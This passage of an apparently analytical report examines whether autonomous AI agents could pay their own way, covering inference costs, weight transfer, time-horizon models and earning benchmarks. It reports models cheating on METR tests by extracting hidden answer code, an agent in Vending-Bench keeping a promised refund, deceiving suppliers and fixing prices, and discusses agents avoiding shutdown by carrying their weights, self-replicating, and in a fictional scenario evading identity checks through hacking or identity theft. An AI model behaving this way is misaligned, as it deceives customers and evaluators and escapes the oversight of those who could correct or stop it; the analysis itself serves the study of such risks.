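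Small agents could pool their money instead. If 247 of them rented the 54 chips together, each would pay about $0.44 an hour, compared with $28 for a private setup. The pool would recover most of the saving as long as nearly all its members stayed busy. But it would then be running a central server, with its members dependent on one installation that the hosting company could switch off. Someone would also have to hold the lease, schedule requests and exclude members who didn't pay. A pool with spare capacity would earn more by selling it to outsiders, which would make it an inference company. The pool could still lack a human owner, but its members would have given up most of the protection from shutdown that an agent gets by carrying its own weights.

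A smaller model reduces the rent. The model with 8 billion weights needs one H100 at $2 an hour, and running it alone costs about $1.80 per million tokens. Providers in 2024 sold a model of that size, Llama 3 8B, for about $0.20 per million, so the lone user pays nine times as much, although the difference is $1.60 instead of $35. By these figures, running a small model alone costs an agent more per token than using DeepSeek-V3, which is more than eighty times as large, costs a customer of a busy service.

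Storing each weight in fewer bits also shrinks a model. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens and the number of chips from 13 to 4. But heavy compression can make a model less accurate, and central services can use the same technique.

Long prompts weaken the case for central services more than any of these measures. To write each new token, a model also has to read stored data about everything earlier in the conversation, called the KV cache. Each request has its own cache, so batching can't share this reading across requests. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 GB. At a context of 100,000 tokens, each request's cache takes up another 36 GB. Serving one user alone therefore requires reading 280 GB per token. Even in an infinitely large batch, each user would still need 36 GB, so batching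 can reduce the reading per user at most eightfold.

Developers have since found ways to compress the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much for each token of context as Mistral Large 2, but its compression requires more arithmetic. That arithmetic also grows with every request, so long contexts still limit the savings from bigger batches. Agents tend to work with long histories, which may be one reason the saving is smaller in the 2026 coding benchmark than in Erdil's example with short prompts.

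The cheapest way to close the gap is to buy hosted inference. Erdil estimated that providers of two Llama models in 2024 charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. If a provider charged double the benchmark's cost for the coding job, the agent would pay $0.16, which is $0.08 more than a company that runs its own machines. The agent could make up $0.08 through savings elsewhere far more easily than it could make up a dollar. The engineering evidence that agents would be outcompeted is therefore strong for those that carry large models and weak for those that buy tokens. However, suppliers can refuse to serve agents that buy tokens, and identity checks by cloud and model providers make refusal easier.

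### What the open-weight lag costs an agent

An agent that hosts its own model can use only open weights, unless it has stolen closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. For routine work, such as sorting invoices or translating product descriptions, this lag may not put the agent at a disadvantage, because an older model already does the job well enough.

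The lag matters most for work AI has only just become able to do. A company with a closed model can sell that work for about four months before an agent with open weights can offer it. By then competition has probably lowered the price, so the agent misses the period of high margins, when a high-cost supplier could most easily survive.

Small differences in reliability also add up over long jobs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step job without an error in about 82% of attempts, compared with about 67% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. These rates are invented, and real agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. An agent with the weaker model has to run more attempts, pay for more checking or accept more unhappy clients.

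The four-month lag is for the best open-weight models, most of which are very large. An agent that switches to a small model to save on rent falls further behind, so it is hard for an agent hosting its own model to stay close to the frontier and keep its hosting bill low. Someone who buys hosted inference can use the best open-weight model without renting a whole machine, or avoid the lag entirely by using a closed model, if the developer accepts them as a customer.

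### What has to move

A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 GB. DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up about 800 GB at that precision. A query is far smaller, since even a prompt of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, is only about 400 KB of text.

Over a connection of one gigabit per second, transferring the 500 GB of weights takes about 67 minutes and sending the query takes about three milliseconds. If the agent is already renting chips at its new location for $28 an hour, it spends about $31 while it waits. Over a connection ten times as fast, the transfer takes under seven minutes and costs about $3.

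Moving the weights is a nuisance for an agent that has to leave a host in a hurry, but it isn't the main obstacle to carrying them. An agent that stays in one place for months moves the file once and uses it millions of times. By comparison, someone sending a 400-kilobyte query every ten seconds would take nearly five months to transmit 500 GB. The agent can also download an open-weight model from a public site near its new host, or store spare copies on cheap disks in advance. However, it still has to rent enough fast memory to hold the whole model for as long as it runs.

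An agent that buys hosted inference avoids the expense of carrying a model, because it can copy itself in seconds by sending only its instructions, memory files and code. Some writers call such agents "personality self-replicators", because they copy a character and its goals.

Every copy of a personality self-replicator sends its requests through a provider, which may notice the pattern and cut off all the copies. Only a handful of companies provide the strongest models, so they could stop most of the copies doing work that requires those models. If open-weight models become good enough for long jobs, an agent that expects people to try to shut it down has more reason to carry its own weights. Even then, cheap jobs with thin margins may suit only a personality self-replicator.

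A personality self-replicator can also change providers, or keep a small local model as a fallback. But instructions that work well on one model may work badly on another. The agent also loses the processing that its old provider had stored, so a new provider has to process the whole history again at least once. In DeepSeek's disclosure, 56% of input tokens were already in its cache, and agents that resend long histories benefit from caching more than most users.

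### Where on-board computing wins

For robots, vehicles and drones, latency often matters more than cost per token. Erdil notes that contacting a server can take around 100 milliseconds, before the server has done any work. A car on a motorway at 30 metres a second travels three metres in that time. A system that brakes or steers needs its computer on board, even if that computer serves one user and sits idle all night.

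Local computing is better when a remote answer would come too late, might not come at all, or would expose private data. A drone may fly where an enemy jams radio signals, and a survey vehicle may work underwater or in a mine. A camera in a care home may have a connection, but its owner may not want to use it because the people it records haven't agreed to have their images sent to an outside company.

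Such systems usually combine on-board and central computing. A delivery robot can use an on-board model to avoid pedestrians and a central service to plan the next day's routes, since the planning can wait a few seconds. The on-board model can be much smaller than a general-purpose assistant because its job is narrower.

Carrying its own model does not make a machine economically autonomous. A car that drives without a network connection still belongs to its owner, who keeps whatever it earns as a taxi. A growing market for on-board computing would therefore be poor evidence that ownerless agents can support themselves. It might help them indirectly by encouraging developers to release better small models and manufacturers to sell cheaper chips, but other small suppliers could use those too.

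### The mobile agents of the 1990s

In the 1990s, many software researchers tried to replace some central services with "mobile agents", programs that could stop in the middle of a task, move to another computer and continue there. The best-known early system was Telescript, which General Magic introduced in 1994.

*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) gives General Magic's case for sending code to data. Suppose a user wants to delete every old file on a distant server. Usually, the user's computer requests a list of files, picks out the old ones and sends a separate request to delete each. Counting replies, deleting *n* files takes 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 202 for a hundred files. A mobile agent carries the rule for selecting files to the server in one message, then finds and deletes them there. White expected the largest gains where connections were slow, expensive or intermittent, as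 they were for home computers on telephone lines.

White also saw a commercial advantage. A user who wanted a new function on somebody else's server normally had to wait for the owner to add it, but an agent could bring the function along. General Magic hoped for an electronic marketplace in which agents would visit shops, compare prices and buy tickets or flowers. Each agent would still act for a person or organisation. Telescript let every server identify that principal, and it issued permits that limited the resources an agent could use.

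In *Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?* (1995), Harrison, Chess and Kershenbaum of IBM saw real benefits in mobile agents, including less traffic between client and server, but concluded that other methods could do everything mobile agents could. Gray, Kotz and colleagues accepted much of this in *Mobile agents* (2000). They listed six strengths, none of them unique to mobile agents, but argued that no competing technique had all six.

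*Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) cites a census from 2000 that listed 72 mobile-agent systems, about one for every month since 1994. Most used Java, including IBM's Aglets, which was probably the most popular of the Java systems. Aglets could move an agent's code and data, but the program had to restart at each destination, and the system lacked Telescript's built-in limits on resources. None of these systems attracted many customers. In *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (January 2002), Kotz, Gray and Rus advised their field to study all kinds of mobile code instead of concentrating on agents.

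In *Mobile Agents*, Vigna (2004) gives ten reasons why mobile agents failed, drawn largely from his experience of building such systems. The agents generally performed worse than simpler methods, and they were hard to design, develop, test and authenticate. Hosts could tamper with them or read their secrets. They needed special software on every host and a shared language for interacting with the programs they encountered. They also behaved much like computer worms, so any network that supported them would also help attackers.

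Carzaniga and colleagues add that the agents often failed to reduce traffic as promised. An agent that collected documents from one server after another grew with every stop, and could move more data than ordinary queries would have. Central search engines such as Google also took away one of the agents' main uses. The agents did better in network management, where an agent looking for the busiest connection had to carry only one number from place to place, but established products already served that market. Carzaniga and colleagues consider security the main reason the agents failed.

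Several of these problems apply to autonomous agents. Vigna's point about secrets is the most serious, because an agent that pays its own bills has to use its wallet key on somebody else's machine. A dishonest host could copy the key and take the money, or alter the agent's instructions to make it work for the host. Sealed hardware offers some protection, but the agent has to find hosts that provide it. Carzaniga and colleagues also ask how a developer could update an agent that is running "in the wild" somewhere unknown. A central service replaces its software in one place, whereas scattered copies of an agent may keep old faults for years.

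The efficiency argument is stronger now than it was then. White wanted to send a small program to a large store of data because that meant moving less data. With a large language model, the program is 500 GB and the question is a few hundred kilobytes, so the same reasoning favours sending the question to the model. But a customer with an enormous private archive, such as years of hospital scans, may do better to bring the model to the data. Personality self-replicators are closer to the agents White had in mind, since they are small, carry their memory with them and use services that stay in place.

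Two of the old obstacles have mostly gone. Agents no longer need hosts with special software, because cloud companies rent servers that run almost any program. A shared technical language is also much less important, because language models can read ordinary web pages and instructions. Carzaniga and colleagues themselves warn that ten years may be too short to judge an idea.

Self-sovereign agents differ from the mobile agents of the 1990s mainly in why they would move. The earlier agents moved to save their users time or traffic, and they disappeared when users found easier ways to get the same result. A self-sovereign agent would move to avoid being shut down, which is useful to the agent even if no customer values it. Customers' indifference to mobile agents in the 1990s is therefore weak evidence about whether self-sovereign agents could persist, although it suggests that nobody will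 pay them extra for being mobile. Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, observed that the only mobile agents to become widespread were malware. Malware doesn't need paying customers or its hosts' consent, so it could spread without the demand that legitimate mobile agents failed to attract.

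## Models of when an autonomous agent could pay its own way

Qu and colleagues write their break-even condition as an inequality:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + retries

An agent can look up most of these prices in advance, but the cost of retries depends on how often it fails. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so retries add *c*(1/*p* − 1) to the cost of each success. This assumes the agent can tell when it has failed. A success rate of 50% doubles the cost of a finished job, and a rate of 5% multiplies it by 20.

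Qu and colleagues say that researchers lack good benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together. They cite MiniMax M2.5, whose developer reports that it costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, the blog-writing agent that earned about $200 in a week would have spent about $168 running continuously, leaving about $32 for tools, a server and fees.

### From time horizons to longer jobs

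METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a set of 228 software tasks with automatic scoring. METR timed software engineers on most of them and used an expert's estimate for the other 29%. In a January note on common misreadings, METR (2026) stresses that a horizon measures the human labour that the AI can replace, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes the same task much faster than a human.

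Predicting success on jobs longer than the horizon requires an assumption about how the success rate falls as jobs get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task has many steps, any of which could end the attempt, so he assumed that the agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The horizon then acts like a half-life, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of its four-hour tasks.

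If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, found 80% horizons only a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than they would be if the risk were constant.

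Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change as the task goes on:

probability of success = exp(−ln 2 × (task length / time horizon)^κ)

The exponent κ (kappa) sets the shape of the success curve. When κ is 1, the formula gives Ord's half-life, and when it is below 1, success falls faster before the horizon and more slowly after it. At a κ of 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, consistent with the range Kwa, West and colleagues found.

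Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. People who get through the early part of a task rarely fail later. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton warns that the data are limited, especially for older models that failed almost at once.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that he had probably been wrong about a constant hazard rate. But METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve. Hamilton compared the two on 14 language models, and each curve fit seven of them better. The curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon but diverge widely away from it. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one.

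A falling curve also doesn't show that the risk of failure falls during any particular task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant but different risks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent completes 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. The success rate drops so little because the agent has already failed almost all the hard tasks by hour ten, and the risk on the easy tasks is low throughout.

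Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks, which carry information that single runs don't, and found no evidence that the risk declines within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the runs suggested a rising risk, but this result depends on assumptions the data can't verify and is weaker in the newer release. Zhao's argument doesn't change the average success rate that a curve predicts for long jobs, but it matters for an agent that retries failed jobs, because some may be nearly impossible for it however often it tries.

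### A model of an agent that starts a business

A model posted on a public forum in February 2026 uses the Weibull formula, with κ at 0.7, to estimate when an agent could support itself. It assumes that an agent makes 80 model calls, at $0.22 each, for every hour the job would take a human. It also assumes that a human professional costs $150 an hour, and that a person checking the agent's work needs a fifth of the time a human would take to do the job.

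On these figures, each hour's worth of work costs $17.60 in computing and $30 in verification, so verification makes up 63% of the cost. The model's author gives a range of 45% to 70% for plausible inputs, but under the formula the share rises to 79% at $0.10 a call. Cheaper inference therefore reduces only the computing cost, which is often the smaller part of the total.

Verification also sets a minimum horizon. Even if computing were free, a company that paid people to check the model's work could not beat a human worker's price on a 40-hour job until the model's horizon reached 12 hours, or on a 160-hour job until it reached 48 hours. This is because the company has to pay for checks on failed attempts too.

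An autonomous agent can replace the human checker with a second AI system. The forum model applies this to an agent with a 40-hour horizon that sells 40-hour jobs. Half of its attempts succeed. The checker would notice 90% of errors on its own, but it shares many of the agent's blind spots, so it catches only 45% of the failures. About 64% of the work the pair delivers is good, and each delivery costs the pair about $1,003. The pair charges $6,000 and, in the model, earns $2–3 million a year.

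An autonomous agent must first set up a business by creating a web presence, arranging a way to be paid and finding clients. The author treats this as a single 160-hour plan. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 16% chance of completing the plan in one attempt, and an 83% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts. The author expected models to reach a 40-hour horizon in November 2027.

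The $1,003 covers inference and retries, which are only two of the five costs in Qu and colleagues' inequality. It leaves out tools, servers and payment fees, as well as the cost of finding clients. It also assumes $0.22 a call, although the author's timeline puts the price at $0.50 once models reach a 40-hour horizon. If the checker's cost rises in proportion, each delivery costs about $2,280. The pair is still very profitable at a price of $6,000, so the result depends mostly on whether it can charge that much.

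### What happens when the price falls

The $6,000 is what a person would charge for 40 hours at $150 an hour. The model therefore has an AI agent competing with human workers, but not with other sellers using the same AI. Under free entry, those sellers would offer the same work at a lower price.

The pair's stated profit of $3,923 per delivery implies that it collects about 82% of the price on average, because some clients reject bad work. It therefore breaks even at a price of about $1,220. Its stated monthly profit implies about 60 deliveries a month. If that number stays fixed, its profit changes with the price as follows.

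| Price of a 40-hour job | Profit per delivery | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $3,923 | $2.8 million |
| $3,000 | $1,460 | $1.1 million |
| $2,000 | $639 | $460,000 |
| $1,500 | $228 | $164,000 |
| $1,220 | about zero | about zero |
| $1,000 | −$182 | −$131,000 |

The pair can survive a large fall in price, which improves its chances while few companies sell such work. But a company with the same model and AI checker would also make money at any price above $1,220. If the company's inference cost a fifth less, it would break even at about $980, where the pair loses about $200 on every delivery.

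The forum model includes one competing company, which has a person check its agent's work, but it seems to overstate that company's costs. It compares the pair, which does 40-hour jobs, with a supervised agent that spends $11,724 per delivery, almost exactly the model's figure for an 80-hour job. The model's own cost table gives $3,808 for a 40-hour job with human checks. At that cost, the company could charge $4,000 for work that is nearly always good and still make a profit.

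A company could also run the same pair and add a human check at the end. The check takes eight hours and costs $1,200, and 64% of the work passes, so each good result costs ($1,003 + $1,200) / 0.64, or about $3,442. A client who needs to be sure of the autonomous pair's work has to do the same check, at $1,875 per good result. The client will therefore pay the pair no more than $1,567 per good result, which is what the pair spends to produce one. If clients don't check, the company can drop its human check, and competition pushes the price towards $1,220.

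Falling prices would also give the pair an incentive to drop its AI checker. In the model, an agent without a checker spends $706 per delivery and breaks even at about $940, although only half its work is good. Below a price of roughly $4,100, the checker costs more than it brings in on a single sale, so it pays for itself only if clients notice the better work and return. The model simulates clients leaving after bad work, but its author had no data to calibrate the simulation.

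In the forum model, a crash in the AI industry leaves a glut of idle chips, which cuts the pair's cost for a ten-hour job from $250 to $23. The model keeps the pair's price fixed at $1,500, so the crash makes it almost impossible to bankrupt. But the glut would make computing cheaper for every other seller too, and they would have reason to undercut the pair's $1,477 margin.

Central services are already cutting costs. In November 2026, OpenAI cut the standard token prices of its Astra model by 20% (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI also claimed that the new version beat its predecessor on a professional-work benchmark at less than a third of the cost. If a company's costs for the 40-hour job fell to a third, it could break even at about $410. At that price, an agent still running the old model would lose about $670 per delivery. An agent that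 buys hosted inference could avoid this loss by switching to the new model, if OpenAI accepted it as a customer.

### Newer horizons and the start-up plan

The forum model starts with a five-hour horizon in February 2026 and doubles it every seven months. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. With a 16-hour horizon, the 160-hour plan succeeds about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 27%.

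METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. This figure is third-hand. If it is right, the 40-hour horizon arrived a year earlier than the forum model predicted, and the start-up plan already has a 16% chance of success. On that trend, the horizon would reach 160 hours and the plan would have a 50% chance around the middle of 2027, rather than in January 2029 as the forum model predicted.

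These probabilities depend heavily on the choice of curve. The table below gives the chance that the 160-hour plan succeeds in one attempt. The logistic column uses a curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which makes the curve match the Weibull curve at both points.

| Time horizon | Constant risk | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | almost zero | 0.04% | 5% |
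| 16 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 160 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For a horizon of 16 hours, the three curves differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The horizon is also uncertain, and METR (2026) reports in a March note on its modelling choices that its margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction. With a 16-hour horizon, that error alone means the Weibull estimate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%. No task in the set METR was then using took longer than 30 hours, so a 160-hour plan was more than five times as long as anything it had tested.

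Failed attempts also cost money. At the forum model's rates, each attempt uses about $2,800 of computing, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon would spend about $17,500 on average before it succeeded, and one with a 16-hour horizon about $91,000. Neither agent has customers at this stage, so someone has to give it the money or it has to steal it. Even an agent that would be very profitable once established may therefore need a sponsor to get started.

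The figures for ten attempts are too optimistic if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason. If a freelance site rejects the agent's identity documents once, it will probably reject them again. In METR's data, Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by the same model on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

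In the extreme case, where 3% of agents have a plan they can always carry out and the rest have one they never can, still only 3% succeed after ten attempts. With an invented correlation of 0.5 between attempts, about 9% would succeed at least once, using the same type of statistical distribution that Nguyen and Fithian use for repeated runs. An agent can improve its chances by changing its approach after each failure, but only if it understands what went wrong.

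However, treating the start-up plan as a single task may be too pessimistic. In the forum model, dividing a long plan among several agents makes success less likely. Ten agents with 40-hour horizons would each have a 69% chance of completing a 16-hour part, but only a 2.6% chance of all succeeding at the first try. But an agent that can tell that a part has failed can repeat only that part. The model allows for this in a chain of separate transactions, which would take about 230 hours of work, including retries. Much of starting a business can be checked in this way, for example by seeing whether a website loads or a payment arrives.

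Choosing a service that people will buy is harder to check, and current models seem weakest at this kind of work. METR's November update included open-ended tasks, one of which was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that the time horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google is far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. He adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

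Models can also pass a test without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. An agent that cheats like this has a shorter horizon in business than on the benchmark, because a client would eventually notice that a program passes its tests but doesn't work.

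On this evidence, the start-up plan was unlikely to succeed in early 2026 but may have become plausible by the end of the year, at least for businesses with quick, visible feedback. The evidence is too uncertain to support the forum model's exact dates.

### From one business to a population

Once an agent has a profitable business, it can pay to start copies. For the copies to outlast efforts to shut them down, Qu and colleagues require that new ones start faster than others stop them. The price of the agents' work affects how fast they can start copies. Suppose each copy must carry out the start-up plan itself, at an expected cost of $17,500. The forum model's pair earns that in little more than two days at $6,000 per delivery, but needs more than five weeks at $1,500. If authorities or hosting companies found and closed the average business within a month, the number of agents would grow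 at the first price and shrink at the second, ignoring the time the plan takes.

*Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional scenario posted on LessWrong that branches off from AI 2027, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In it, a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and people send out copies with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. About 100,000 "rogue" AIs are running by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027.

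In the scenario, 70% of rogue agents in November concentrate on earning money, legally or illegally, and another 20% work on cyberwarfare with state resources. The earners are the fastest-growing group because many of them start with money from the people who launched them, and because they spend most of their income on more computing. Most of the earners send money to the people or companies that deployed them, so only a minority are fully economically autonomous. The scenario counts the others as rogue because their deployers can no longer control them.

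Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the forum model's prices. At 60 deliveries a month, the pair does the work of about 14 full-time employees. Seventy thousand such agents would do the work of nearly a million people and earn about $200 billion a year. They could hardly add that much labour without lowering the price of the work. The scenario includes a dark-web marketplace for hiring the agents but doesn't estimate how much anyone would pay for their work.

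Its author had at first expected larger effects, but told a commenter that the population could reach at most a few million. The rogue AIs of 2027 run Agent-2, a fictional model with roughly human ability at many tasks, and the author thinks it is too large for the available hardware to run more copies than that. Running DeepSeek-V3 for a single user costs $28 an hour in Erdil's estimate, so a million agents with private copies would pay about $245 billion a year. If they shared machines in groups of 247, they would pay about $4 billion a year, but shutting down one installation would stop 247 agents at once.

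Governments in the scenario can't eliminate all the rogue AIs without closing most data centres, so they pursue the most harmful ones first. Cloud companies have to check their customers' identities, but many rogue AIs evade the checks by hacking, bribery or identity theft. One cloud provider, or an employee there, notices that copies of Agent-2 are renting its machines, takes the weights and sells access to them. This makes the agents' host their competitor. The scenario describes how the weights spread but not what happens to the agents' income.

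| Model | Price of the agent's work | Competitors | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues' inequality | Takes revenue as given | None in the inequality | A separate condition: new copies must start faster than others are stopped |
| Forum model of February 2026 | What a person would charge, even when inference becomes very cheap | Human workers, and a company that pays for human checks; nobody sells the same unchecked work for less | None; the agent's plans fail only through its own mistakes |
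| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | None stated; most agents earn enough to fund more copies | Stronger models replace older ones; AI companies fight rogue AIs but don't undercut them | Governments and AI companies stop the most harmful; many others evade identity checks |

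## Controlled tests of agents that must earn money or sustain themselves

In the forum model, the agent succeeds at half of its 40-hour jobs and sells the results at human prices. Researchers have tested assumptions like these by giving AI agents old freelance projects to redo, simulated shops to run and energy budgets to manage. Most of these tests measure what an agent produces but leave out some or all of its running costs.

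### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files, the finished work, and the time and price. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

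Three people compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed 94% of the time. The best agent at launch, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Across all the agents, 46% of the work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

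The scores rose quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the gain came from a better set-up, in which a second AI agent criticised each piece of work and the first revised it. Fable 5's score was the highest at the time, but Anthropic has since released newer models, so the best agents can probably do more now.

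These projects still leave out much of what a freelancer does. The benchmark excludes work that requires talking to the client or joining a team, and the agents don't have to find customers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that such tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole professions. Epoch AI also tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

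### What the projects would earn after costs

One of the benchmark's measures, "dollars earned", is the total of the freelancers' original fees for the projects an agent completes, without subtracting the cost of running the agent. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The six projects it completed paid about $287 each, less than half the average project fee. Manus earned about $7 per attempt across all 240 attempts, so an agent with the same results would lose money if its average cost per attempt were higher than that.

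For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety limited what an agent could spend on each project. The table compares that limit with the income from an average attempt, assuming that completed projects pay the average fee of $633.

| Model | Projects completed | Income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

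An agent using Fable 5 would lose about $50 per attempt if it always spent up to the limit, and one using Opus 4.8 would roughly break even. Actual spending was lower, because the Center chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach, so some of these agents may have made a profit. But the income figures are generous, since Fable 5 would earn about $45 per attempt instead of $100 if it completed mostly cheaper projects, as Manus did.

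An autonomous agent also wouldn't have to attempt every job. Suppose it takes only $200 jobs that it completes half the time, and spends $50 on each attempt. Each success then costs it $100 on average, leaving a $100 profit. This fits Qu and colleagues' argument that profit from one narrow line of work is enough, although a company with the same model could choose the same jobs.

To choose well, the agent has to assess its own work accurately. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%.

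These figures imply that the judge rejected roughly 80% to 89% of the bad work, while the AI checker in the forum model catches 45% of failures. But nearly all the work was bad, so the failures that the judge accepted still outnumbered the successes. At most 35% of the GPT-5.5 work that the judge accepted was good enough for a client. An AI checker is therefore much less useful to an agent that usually fails than to one that succeeds half the time.

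Some failures are also hard to see without professional software. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

Agents in the benchmark were also no less successful on projects that took people longer, which weakens one of the assumptions behind the business models based on time horizons. They finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Outside software, an agent's chance of success may therefore depend more on the type of work than on its length, and the forum model's success rates for 40-hour jobs may not apply.

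### Who benefits when an agent works cheaply

Mazeika and colleagues have another measure, "autoflation", that does include running costs. It is the percentage by which the price of all 240 projects falls if the buyer always uses the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the freelancers' fees)

If a freelancer charges $200 for a project that an agent can complete for $10, "dollars earned" records $200 in earnings for the agent, whereas autoflation records a $190 saving for the buyer. Dollars earned therefore describes a market in which the agent can charge as much as a person and make a good living. Autoflation describes a market with free entry, in which the buyer keeps the saving and the agent makes no profit.

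Neither measure includes the cost of failed attempts. When an agent fails, autoflation counts only the freelancer's usual fee as the buyer's cost. The "cost savings" measure on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page counts each failure as a saving of zero instead of a loss. A real business would also have to recover the cost of its failures.

### A simulated vending business

Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests whether an agent can run a simple business over months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500, orders stock from simulated suppliers by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

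Claude's worst run lost money, and every model had runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, then got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, an agent believed it had closed the business and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. An average can hide such failures, which matter a great deal to an ownerless agent because nobody will restart it with another $500.

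The original Vending-Bench score subtracts the daily fee but not the cost of the model's tokens. Those costs could change which settings are best for an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not at "max", which allows more tokens. An agent that paid for its own tokens would have had no reason to choose "max".

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000, the highest balance up to then. It promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it misled suppliers to get better prices. In a version of the test where several agents run machines in the same place, it persuaded its competitors to fix prices.

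Price-fixing works in that version because no new seller can enter and undercut the group. Real customers and suppliers can also dispute payments or stop dealing with a dishonest seller. The results suggest that capable agents may cheat when told to make money, but don't show that cheating would keep an agent in business for long.

### Agents that pay for their own energy

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 simulated worlds in which agents used energy to keep running. Each world contained six agents, all based on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day plus 0.08 per model call, and dropped out when it had none left.

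There were three computer-security puzzles each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy. Correct solutions were the only source of new energy. The agents could send messages, hold elections and transfer energy to each other. In most worlds Zhang and Shang told the agents to survive, but they gave them no economic strategy.

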